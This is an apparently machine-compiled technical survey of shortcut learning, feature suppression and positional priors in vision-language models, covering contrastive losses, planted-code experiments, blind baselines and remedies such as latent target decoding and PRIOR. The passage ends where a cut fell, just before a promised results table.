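# Shortcut learning and positional priors in vision-language models

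## How vision-language models are trained and what a shortcut is

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. Some of these models find photographs that fit a description, or sort pictures into categories that the user names. Others answer questions about a photograph, a chart or a medical scan. Most of their training material comes from the web, where the right answer to a question about an image usually occurs alongside some other pattern, such as a stock phrase, a typical background or a usual place in the caption. A model can come to rely on that pattern instead of on what the picture shows, which researchers call a shortcut. A related fault is the positional prior, a tendency to favour certain positions in the input regardless of what they contain. How such habits form depends on what training rewards, and two training methods dominate.

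### Matching images to captions

One training method produces a dual encoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for a text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training the network only to match whole texts to images was an easier task and proved far more efficient.

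Training proceeds in batches of N pairs; CLIP's batches held 32,768. The model scores every image in the batch against every caption, and the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,u_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $u_j$ is the vector of caption $j$. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences in score matter. For each image, dividing the exponentiated score of its own caption by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all captions in the batch gives the probability that the model assigns to the true caption. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A model that cannot tell the captions apart gives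 each a probability of 1/N, for a loss of log N, or about 10.4 at CLIP's batch size. CLIP averages this loss with the equivalent loss for matching each caption to its image.

The formula is a version of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. They also showed that log N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things matched, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The bound concerns the amount of shared information, not its kind, so a serial number in both the picture and the caption would serve as well as a dog in both.

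### Predicting text from image tokens

The other recipe produces a multimodal language model. An ordinary language model represents short pieces of text, called tokens, as vectors and predicts each token from those before it. To add images, developers attach a vision encoder, which produces a vector for each patch of the image, and a projector, which converts these vectors into the format of the language model's tokens. The LLaVA model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a single matrix as the projector and took its vision encoder from CLIP, so image details that CLIP's encoder drops never reach the language model. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses a two-layer network as the projector, which compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token.

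Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid x_i, q_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $q_i$ the text that comes with it and $a_i$ the answer or caption to produce. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the right words. It makes no difference whether that probability came from the image or from the surrounding text, and a good language model can guess many words from the text. This is the source of the language prior: what a model would answer from the text alone, without the image. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it similarly, as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text.

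Developers differ in how much of the network they train on images. Lee and colleagues trained only a 50-million-parameter projector and left the 743-billion-parameter language model unchanged, which preserved everything it had learned from text. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, then the whole network on about a trillion more. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the field increasingly includes images from the start of training. In the version of this approach that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the loss still covers only the text tokens.

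Order enters these networks by two routes. The first is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to tokens before it. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual formula for attention, the step in which each token gathers information from others:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ measures how relevant each token is to each other token, $d$ is a scaling constant, and $V$ holds the information to pass on. The mask $M$ sets each token's weights on later tokens to zero. If the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can therefore draw on the image's tokens, but not the reverse. CLIP's text encoder, which reads at most 76 tokens, also uses such a mask.

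The second route is the position encoding, which gives the network each token's position. Qwen3-VL encodes the position of visual input in time, height and width. Its training data also include web pages and books with images interleaved in the text, and the Qwen team kept the pages in their natural order. An image's position in such documents carries information, so a model can benefit from learning it.

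### What web captions are like

Many captions in web datasets are alt-text, the brief descriptions that web pages include for readers who cannot see the images. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, describe web captions as typically "short, formulaic, and noisy", and other work supports all three adjectives. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), a model rewrote the captions of a large dataset, and their average length rose from 10.22 to 49.43. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that repeated captions made up 5.82% of a sample from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. "Patent Drawing" alone occurred 10,027 times in a sample of at most 20 million. At that rate, a batch of CLIP's size would contain well over a dozen images with this caption, and the model could not tell from the text which caption belonged to which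 image.

Web captions can be very noisy. Radford and colleagues found that many titles in YFCC100M, a set of 100 million photographs, were automatic file names. When they kept only images with a title or description in natural English, 15 million remained. *MONET* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, also notes that original web captions sometimes miss the content of the image entirely or describe something unrelated. The Qwen team now uses a model to rewrite web captions before training, which removes much of the noise. However, long captions have their own regularities, such as often opening with a summary.

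### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules succeed on images arranged like the training set, testing on such images cannot show which rule the network learned.

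The shortcut in this example depended on the network's architecture as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken it, because such a network applies the same detectors all over an image.

The word "shortcut" can refer to the cue as well as the rule. In this sense, a shortcut is a cue that lowers the training loss or raises benchmark scores but is not the evidence that the task is meant to test. For vision-language models, the intended evidence is the image content that should decide the answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that deciding what is intended takes judgement. Grass does make a cow more likely, so a model that uses grass will do well as long as cows stay in fields, but its score does not prove that it recognises cows. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen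 and colleagues, 2024) plants artificial shortcuts in image-caption data and adapts the definition to contrastive training, where a shortcut is an easily learned feature that minimises the loss without necessarily being enough for the task.

A network can favour a shortcut even when the intended evidence predicts the answer just as well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this with synthetic images in which they controlled shape, texture and colour. They trained two standard image classifiers on data where a pair of these features predicted the label equally well, then measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. One feature always dominated, with colour dominating shape and shape dominating texture. The same ranking held in the untrained networks, so the dominant feature was the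 one that had been easier to read from the start. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A second experiment used strings of 32 ones and zeros as inputs. Half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a feature that required a more complex computation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90% of the time. The experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, and none of the networks learned from captions, so the exact ranking of colour, shape and texture may not carry over to CLIP or Qwen3-VL. The more useful, general finding is that a network may fail to use a good cue in its training data because an easier one is present.

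### Three ways in which position can matter

Position is an especially easy cue to misread, because a model may depend on it for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a position matters because important content usually appears there. If the first sentence of a caption names the main objects, removing it will hurt retrieval even for a model that understood every sentence perfectly. Such a result shows where the information was but provides little evidence about the model.

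A positional prior is a tendency to favour content or answers at a certain position regardless of what is there. A model with such a prior might choose the first of four images more often than the others, even after the experimenter shuffles them. A model can learn this prior if the key content nearly always comes first in its training data, because attending to the first position then works nearly as well as finding the content.

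In some tasks, order is part of the evidence. Reversing the frames of a video of a door opening makes the door appear to close, so the model's answer should change. Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp before each group of video frames so that the model can use their order. Order sensitivity is a fault only when the answer changes after a rearrangement that should not matter.

### Telling a shortcut from the intended evidence

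An experimenter can separate these cases by altering only the suspected cue, or only the intended evidence, and checking whether the answer changes with it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which the cue and the evidence conflict. Standard networks classified an image with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

When the suspected cue is position, the method is a permutation test: ask the same question with the inputs rearranged and count the changed answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) sets out two precautions. Answer labels have to be traced back to their content, since "B" before a shuffle and "D" after it may be the same option. Models also sometimes change their answers when nothing has moved, so the study subtracts a baseline:

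$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{perm}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same}}$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 answers change across several orderings, and 12 of 100 change across the same number of repetitions of one ordering. Order then accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points. The study counts a question as flipped if any ordering produces a different answer, so trying more orderings can only raise the rate. Flip rates are therefore comparable only if they are measured with the same number of orderings.

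A flip rate alone does not show a positional prior, because a model may change its answers after every shuffle without favouring any position. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work separated the two. To show a prior, an experimenter has to find that the answers lean towards a particular position.

A model's blind baseline is its score when the intended evidence, the image, is withheld. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, uses it to estimate how well models can answer from the wording of the questions and options alone. Lee and colleagues report blind baselines for their adapted language model, GLM-5.2, on MMMU, a set of exam questions with figures; MMMU-Pro, its harder successor; and BLINK, a test of visual perception.

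| Benchmark | Random guessing | Blind | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

On MMMU, adding the image raised the score by less than eight points, and the score without it was already far above chance. The small gain on questions with several images can also be explained by the projector's training, which used only single images, and by the 44.5% of responses that contained no readable answer.

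Vision-language models often score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*MIRAGE*, 2026) ran four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on the held-out test. However, a model's scores fell markedly when the researchers told it that it had no image and should guess.

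Some of this success is luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions correctly without the image, but five attempts at a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess. Repeating the test helps identify lucky answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model tested without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once and only 4 on all three attempts, about what guessing would produce. Even a high, stable score without images shows only that the questions can be answered without them. Testing whether a model uses an image when it has one requires changing the image while keeping the question the same.

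Dual encoders rank items instead of producing answers, so they need a different score, usually recall@k, which is the share of searches in which the right item appears among the top k results. Suppose five searches of 1,000 photographs, each using a different caption, rank the right photograph 1st, 1st, 3rd, 7th and 40th. Recall@1 is 40%, recall@5 is 60% and recall@10 is 80%. If moving one sentence within each caption changes the ranks to 2nd, 1st, 6th, 7th and 40th, recall@1 drops to 20% and recall@5 to 40%, but recall@10 stays at 80%. Recall at a large k can therefore miss an effect of position that shows up in recall@1.

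## Why matching images to captions rewards the easiest shared cue

Once a dual encoder can use one detail to tell the true caption from the others in its batch, learning further details lowers the contrastive loss very little. This often leads to feature suppression, in which a model uses some of the features that could identify the right match and ignores the others. Bleeker and colleagues offer a theorem that contrastive training loses useful information when an image has several captions and, more convincingly, an experiment that measures how much it can lose.

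### The argument from two captions

One example is a photograph with two captions. Both mention a couple of boats and a car, but only the first says the car is red, and only the second says it is on a street. A good vector for this photograph would hold all four details, since a user might search for any of them.

Bleeker and colleagues define three kinds of image vector, using $x_I$ for the image, $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the captions, $z$ for the image's vector, and $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ for mutual information.

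- A vector is sufficient for caption A if $I(z;x_A)=I(x_I;x_A)$, which means that it keeps everything the image reveals about that caption. Here it must include the boats, the car and the colour.
- A vector is minimally sufficient for caption A if it holds the least information about the image of all the sufficient vectors. It includes the boats, the car and the colour, but not the street.
- A vector is task-optimal if it is sufficient for every caption. It includes all four details.

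Theorem 1 states that contrastive training produces minimally sufficient vectors, and that these are never task-optimal. The proof divides the relevant information into a part S that both captions share, a part $C_A$ that only the first caption contains, and a part $C_B$ that only the second contains. A task-optimal vector holds all three parts, while a vector that is minimally sufficient for caption B lacks $C_A$. If $C_A$ is greater than zero, then

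$$C_A + C_B + S > C_B + S$$

The inequality is plainly true, so the theorem depends on its premise that training produces minimally sufficient vectors. Bleeker and colleagues assume this instead of deriving it from the InfoNCE loss. They take it from *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which gives a good argument for sufficiency. Two learned vectors cannot share more information than their inputs share, so a powerful enough network that maximises the information shared by the vectors will end up with sufficient ones. For minimality, Wang and colleagues argue only that all the supervision for one input comes from the other, so the network will tend to ignore whatever the two do not share. But although InfoNCE does not reward keeping this extra information, it has no term that penalises keeping it. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge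 this and point to earlier evidence that suppression happens anyway.

The theorem is also limited because it concerns a vector that is minimal for a single caption. In each pass through the training data, a photograph appears with all its captions, and the image encoder has no information about which one its vector will have to match. What the model needs to learn also depends on the other photographs in the batch. If another one also showed boats and a car, a vector without the street would do worse on the second caption. If no other photograph did, the boats and the car would already identify the image, and neither the colour nor the street would help much.

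Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove a weaker result that fits the loss better. They assume that each feature of the data is spread evenly over a sphere and that the number of negatives (the non-matching items in a batch) grows without limit. They show that, for any given feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it ignores that feature completely or distinguishes all its values.

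*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) splits the loss into one part that pulls matching vectors together and another that spreads all the vectors apart. A single feature with enough evenly spread values can minimize both parts, so learning a second feature would not lower the loss. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes feature suppression, in which learning one feature keeps the network from learning another, to the spreading part. InfoNCE therefore allows suppression but does not require it, and the outcome depends on which features a network learns most easily.

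An encoder with a lower loss can represent some features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images. Those with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse.

### How far a short code can lower the loss

A simple calculation shows how little information a model needs. Suppose that every image-caption pair carries a random code of n bits, which appears in both the picture and the text. A model that reads only the code can rule out every caption with a different code, but it has to guess among those with the same one. If K of the other B − 1 captions in the batch have the same code, the true caption gets a probability of 1/(1 + K), for a loss of ln(1 + K). The average value of K is (B − 1)/2ⁿ. Because the logarithm flattens as its input grows, the average loss is at most

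$$\ln\left(1+\frac{B-1}{2^n}\right)$$

These losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a batch of 256 pairs, the formula gives:

| Code length | Other captions with the same code, on average | Highest average loss from reading only the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 255 | 5.55 nats |
| 4 bits | 15.9 | 2.83 nats |
| 8 bits | 1.0 | 0.69 nats |
| 12 bits | 0.06 | 0.06 nats |

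Without a code, the model performs at chance. A 4-bit code, which has only 16 possible values, cuts the loss by about half, though it carries no information about the scene. With a 12-bit code, understanding every photograph perfectly could lower the loss by at most another 0.06 nats.

With a larger batch, the same code leaves more of the loss for the model to reduce by learning content. At CLIP's batch size, the 4-bit code would only reduce the loss from 10.40 to 7.63. However, each extra bit of code cancels out a doubling of the batch. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments and note that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion.

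The formula gives the loss a model can reach by reading only the code, but it does not show that training will produce such a model. Chen and colleagues tested this using SimCLR, which applies a contrastive loss to two altered copies of the same image instead of an image and a caption. They added a random code to each image as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, and kept the code the same in both copies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. Changing the batch size or the contrastive loss did not prevent this. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the code had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero when each image had its own visible watermark in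 the top-left corner.

Ordinary image content can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels, and enlarged the second in steps from the same size to 80 by 80. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify small digits from a contrastive network's features. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 20.3% as the second digit grew, close to the 16.6% for an untrained network. Accuracy stayed at about 99% for a network trained on digit labels. The small digit remained just as legible, so the contrastive network had stopped representing it because the larger digit made matching easier.

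### A code planted in photographs and captions

Bleeker and colleagues adapted this design to captioned images from two standard collections, Flickr30k (31,000 photographs) and MS-COCO (123,287), both of which have five captions per photograph. Their code was a six-digit number. They placed images of the digits across the top of the photograph and added the same digits to the end of each caption, so that one caption ended "in a baseball game. 1 0 1 9 9 2". The spaces kept the digits as separate tokens. For each digit, they picked a random image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that a model could not rely on one particular drawing. In the main condition, every photograph had its own number, which also appeared in all five of its captions.

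They fine-tuned CLIP on these data for five passes and trained VSE++, a smaller dual encoder, from scratch for 30. Both models were trained with the InfoNCE loss. They were scored by recall sum, which adds recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10 for retrieving captions from images and images from captions. The maximum is 600.

After fine-tuning with codes, CLIP and VSE++ both scored perfectly when the test set also contained codes, but much worse when it didn't. On Flickr30k without codes, CLIP's recall sum was 543.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 436 after fine-tuning with codes. For VSE++, it fell from 409 to about 3, and the right photograph appeared in the top ten 1.0% of the time, the same as if the 1,000 test photographs were ordered at random. On MS-COCO, CLIP fell from 447.5 to 149.4 and VSE++ from 363.8 to 0.7. CLIP may have lost more on MS-COCO partly because it trained for longer,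 since five passes through a dataset four times the size involve many more updates.

The digits cover part of the photograph and make the captions strange, which could itself have harmed learning. To check this, Bleeker and colleagues put codes only on the photographs or only on the captions, so the codes could not help with matching. CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped only slightly, mainly when the codes were on MS-COCO captions. Giving every pair the same number did not affect CLIP either. The damage therefore came from a code that could identify the pair, and it increased with the number of bits, as the calculation above would suggest.

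CLIP began with useful features, but after fine-tuning with codes it scored lower on ordinary photographs than it had before any fine-tuning. Training had therefore weakened features the model already had, as it sometimes did in Hermann and Lampinen's small classifiers.

Whether this counts as suppression depends on the definition. For Robinson and colleagues, an encoder suppresses a feature only if changing the feature's value leaves the distribution of the encoder's vectors the same. VSE++ comes close to this for everything except the code, but CLIP does not, since it still matches most photographs to their captions. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a representation suppresses features if it misses at least one feature from a chosen set. Both models would meet this definition if the set included the details that matter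 for matching captions.

The VSE++ result also goes beyond Theorem 1, which concerns details that captions do not share. The experiment shows that even details in every caption can be lost when an easier cue is present. A minimally sufficient vector would lose the red of the car or the street, but it would keep the boats and the car, because both captions mention them. VSE++ lost the shared content too. Bleeker and colleagues conclude that, under contrastive training, the model learned only the easy features it needed to lower the loss.

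### Latent target decoding

The first remedy gives the caption encoder an extra task that does not depend on the other captions in the batch (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022, *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval*).

An obvious choice would be to reconstruct the caption word by word from its vector. The trouble is the language prior, which would let a good decoder largely ignore the vector. Latent target decoding avoids it by reconstructing a summary of the whole caption at once:

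1. A general-purpose sentence encoder called Sentence-BERT converts each training caption into a target vector $y$. This encoder has learned from a large amount of text, so the target should contain most of the caption's meaning.
2. The caption encoder under training produces its own vector $z$, which the contrastive loss compares with the image vectors as usual.
3. A small three-layer network tries to predict $y$ from $z$. Its error is one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction $\hat y$ and the target:

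$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = 1-\frac{\hat y\cdot y}{\lVert\hat y\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

4. Training lowers this error along with the contrastive loss. Afterwards, the developers discard the small network.

If the caption encoder kept only the code, the small network could not recover what the caption describes, and the error would stay high. The method does not directly require the image encoder to keep this information. However, the image encoder has to match caption vectors that now contain more of the scene, which puts some pressure on it to encode more of the scene too.

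The two losses can pull in different directions. The simplest approach is to add them, with a weight β on the reconstruction error. The other is to minimise the contrastive loss subject to the condition that the reconstruction error stays below a limit η:

$$\max_\lambda\min\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\eta}-1\right)$$

The minimum is over the networks' weights. The multiplier λ grows while the error is above the limit and shrinks once it is below, so training emphasizes reconstruction only when the error is too high. In the original experiments on small models, Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke found that the limit improved retrieval and the simple sum did not. In the later experiments with codes, the limit worked best for VSE++ and the sum for CLIP.

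### Implicit feature modification

The second remedy, from Robinson and colleagues, changes the contrastive task itself. They had first tried making the task harder by lowering the temperature or choosing negatives that resembled the true match. With either change, the encoder captured shape and texture better but colour worse on the synthetic images. They explained this trade-off by proving that if the matching and non-matching items all have the same value of some feature, the encoder that minimises the loss will suppress that feature, because it cannot help to tell the items apart.

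Implicit feature modification instead weakens whatever the encoder is currently relying on. For each example, it moves the vector of the true match away from the query and moves the vectors of the negatives towards it, by the amount that raises the loss most within a fixed budget ε. The best direction turns out to be along the query vector itself, so there is no need to search for it. For an image $i$ with similarity $s_{ij}$ to caption $j$, the altered loss is

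$$-\log\frac{\exp((s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp((s_{ij}+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so the encoder can also keep learning from the unaltered vectors.

Suppose a model scores the true caption 0.5 higher than each of 255 others, at a temperature of 0.05. The ordinary loss is 0.01 nats, so training changes the model little. With ε = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the altered loss is 0.49 nats. The model can lower this loss by learning other features that distinguish the pair, but also by giving the code more weight.

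In Robinson and colleagues' original image-only experiments, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The benefits on real images were smaller. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best budget. On lung scans, the features explained 61.5% of the variation in a breathing measure, up from 56.6%.

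Bleeker and colleagues tested both remedies on the planted codes. The table gives recall sums on test data without codes. Each remedy had its own comparison runs, so the starting scores differ slightly.

| Model and dataset | Trained without codes | Codes, then codes with latent target decoding | Codes, then codes with implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 → 463.6 | 436.7 → 495.2 |
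| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 → 274.6 | 2.9 → 3.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 → 223.4 | 159.4 → 235.5 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 → 71.3 | 0.6 → 0.7 |

Latent target decoding helped both models. It helped VSE++ on Flickr30k the most, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Its smallest gain, 27 points for CLIP on Flickr30k, is less certain than the others because the three comparison runs had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Implicit feature modification recovered more than half of CLIP's loss on Flickr30k and about a quarter on MS-COCO, but did not help VSE++.

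The likely reason is that CLIP had already learned other features, which became useful again when the code was weakened. VSE++ had not yet learned any, so strengthening the code was the easier way to lower its loss. This would also explain why the method had worked from scratch on the synthetic images. Those images came in only ten colours, so colour alone left many candidates and shape and texture still helped narrow them down, whereas a unique number leaves only one candidate.

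Without planted codes in the training data, neither remedy made much difference to CLIP. Latent target decoding raised VSE++'s score by about 11 points on Flickr30k and 7 on MS-COCO, while implicit feature modification lowered it by about 9 and 4. If ordinary captions contained a shortcut as strong as the planted one, latent target decoding should have helped far more.

### From planted codes to real captions

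The planted code is close to a worst case because it appears on every pair, identifies the pair uniquely, and is easy to read in both the image and the caption. The experiment shows that InfoNCE does not stop a model from neglecting useful content in favor of such a cue, but it does not show how often web captions contain one. Bleeker and colleagues say that it remains unclear how much caption-specific information models lose. They also tested only two models, two datasets and one loss. Unlike a random number, natural cues such as a summary sentence at the start of a caption or words printed in the picture usually reveal something about the scene. A model that relies on them may therefore do well on many searches and fail only on those that depend on other details. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of sound and text, notes that the best-known demonstrations of suppression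 rely on altered inputs, and instead examines when ordinary captions about emotion cause a model to represent emotion at all.

The best recent evidence from real text comes from radiology. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained dual encoders on 60,000 chest X-rays with their reports. They tracked how well the models detected 14 kinds of finding without further training. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model scores a scan with the finding above a scan without it. With full reports, the average AUC rose to 66.1% and then fell to 60.1%, even as the training loss kept improving. An ordinary classifier with the same image network did not decline late in training, so general overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

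Gao and colleagues trace the decline to reports that fit more than one patient. "No pleural effusion", for example, is true of many scans in a batch. If m reports in the batch are true of a scan, a model that judges only their meaning must score them equally, so its loss cannot go below ln m. To go lower, it has to single out the report the radiologist wrote for that scan. Here the model learns the content first and only incidental cues can reduce the remaining loss, whereas in the code calculation the code came first and content could reduce the remaining loss.

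They also show how this affects training. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the reports, $e$ the standard target, which puts everything on the paired report, and $q$ a target that divides the probability equally among the m true ones. The direction in which training pushes the scores is

$$e-p=(q-p)+(e-q)$$

The first term teaches the model which reports are true and disappears once it has learned this. The second term stays the same throughout and rewards anything that separates the paired report from equally true ones, such as its exact wording or a marker at the edge of the scan.

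Gao and colleagues saw this pattern when they checked which parts of the scan matched a phrase about an enlarged heart. At the model's best point, the strongest match fell in the correct region 39.4% of the time. By the end of training this had dropped to 21.3%, and the matches had moved towards markers and medical devices. The team also built artificial scenes of simple objects, with descriptions that overlapped in the same way as the reports. Performance again rose and then fell, peaking at about the point where the loss reached ln m, whose true value was known for these scenes.

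CorLIP, the proposed remedy, counts any text as a match if its findings agree with the scan. A program extracts the findings from every report in advance. With single sentences as the text, standard training peaked at an AUC of 68.2% and ended at 66.5%, while one version of CorLIP reached 75.8% and stayed there. Some of this gain may come from the medical knowledge in the extraction program, so the lack of a decline is better evidence for the theory than the higher score. CorLIP was less reliable on the short summaries that radiologists write at the end of a report, where the AUC still fell from 70.8% to 63.4%.

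This work also complicates the usual advice to use larger batches. A larger batch increases the reward for learning features the model has not yet used to separate the pairs. These features are the content of the photograph if the model has learned only a short code, but the wording of the reports and the markers on the scans if it has already learned what the reports mean. With 1,024 pairs per batch, standard training on the X-rays never did much better than random guessing. Gao and colleagues argue that web captions rarely have this problem because most describe only their own image, though stock captions such as "Patent Drawing" are an exception.

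Position can also be the easy cue. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to use InfoNCE inside a text-only language model, where parts of the network had to pick out their own later internal states from a set of alternatives. These parts learned to encode only each token's position in the text. The researchers then took the alternatives from the same position in other documents, which made position useless, and the network learned to recognise the document instead. Each time, the network used whichever signal still distinguished the correct state from the alternatives, and neither solution involved predicting what came next.

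Other recent remedies, like latent target decoding, add a task that requires more of the caption. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that contrastive training leaves fine details unused even when captions state them explicitly. It adds a classification task that uses all the words in the caption, which improved classification and retrieval with both original web captions and richer rewritten ones.

Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, return to word-by-word reconstruction, but with a fixed decoder that cannot adapt to the captions. The decoder must produce a different caption of the same image, which discourages the encoder from memorising exact wording. A second loss brings the encodings of paraphrases closer together. They tested whether models could tell a correct caption from a similar wrong one, such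 as "a horse eating grass" from "grass eating a horse". After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from MS-COCO, CLIP's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 64.1%. The strongest earlier method reached 62.4%, so most of the gain was possible without reconstruction. The training also included wrong captions written to resemble the correct ones, which Kwon and colleagues note can teach a model the patterns of those captions instead of the relations between words.

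## Caption wording that gives the answer away

A model that learns regularities in the wording of captions can often answer without using the picture. These regularities are extreme in the wrong captions that researchers write for training, but ordinary captions have them too. In some datasets, a program wrote the captions from the answer key, so they state part of the answer.

### Words that follow from other words

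Standard training on captions weights every token equally, although most of the words may have nothing to do with the picture. In *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 captions from CapsFusion, a collection of 120 million image-text pairs, and found that only 31.3% of the words related directly to the image. The rest were background information, stylistic wording or website text. One example caption mentions a small house with a front yard and a lawn, then gives the house's Seattle address and recent sale price, neither of which is visible in the image.

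The remaining words cause two problems. A phrase such as "was recently sold for" is easy to predict from the text, so the model can lower its loss on it without using the image. The price cannot be inferred from the text or the image, so training on it rewards the model for stating details that the image does not show. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributes to hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image.

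Their method, PRIOR, gives more weight to words that are hard to predict without the image:

1. They fine-tune a text-only language model, Llama-3-8B, on about 5 million captions. This is the reference model.
2. For each token $t_i$ in another 3 million captions, they record the probability $p_r(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ that the reference model assigns to it, given the tokens before it.
3. They give the token a weight of $w_i = (1-p_r(t_i \mid t_{<i}))^{\alpha}$, normally with $\alpha = 1$.
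4. They train the multimodal model on the same captions with their images, using these weights in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRIOR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{k\,w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}\log p(t_i\mid v,t_{<i})$$

Here $v$ is the image and $k$ is the number of tokens in the caption. Suppose a caption has three tokens, with reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.5, so PRIOR multiplies their losses by 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The factor $k$ keeps the total loss at about its usual size, so developers do not have to retune the learning rate.

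Chen and colleagues tested PRIOR on two models, one that combines CLIP's vision encoder with a small language model and one without a separate vision encoder. After 5,000 training steps, PRIOR's scores were on average 18.61% higher than those of ordinary training for the first model and 7.93% higher for the second. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The table shows the first model's scores at the end of training and at the best point during training.

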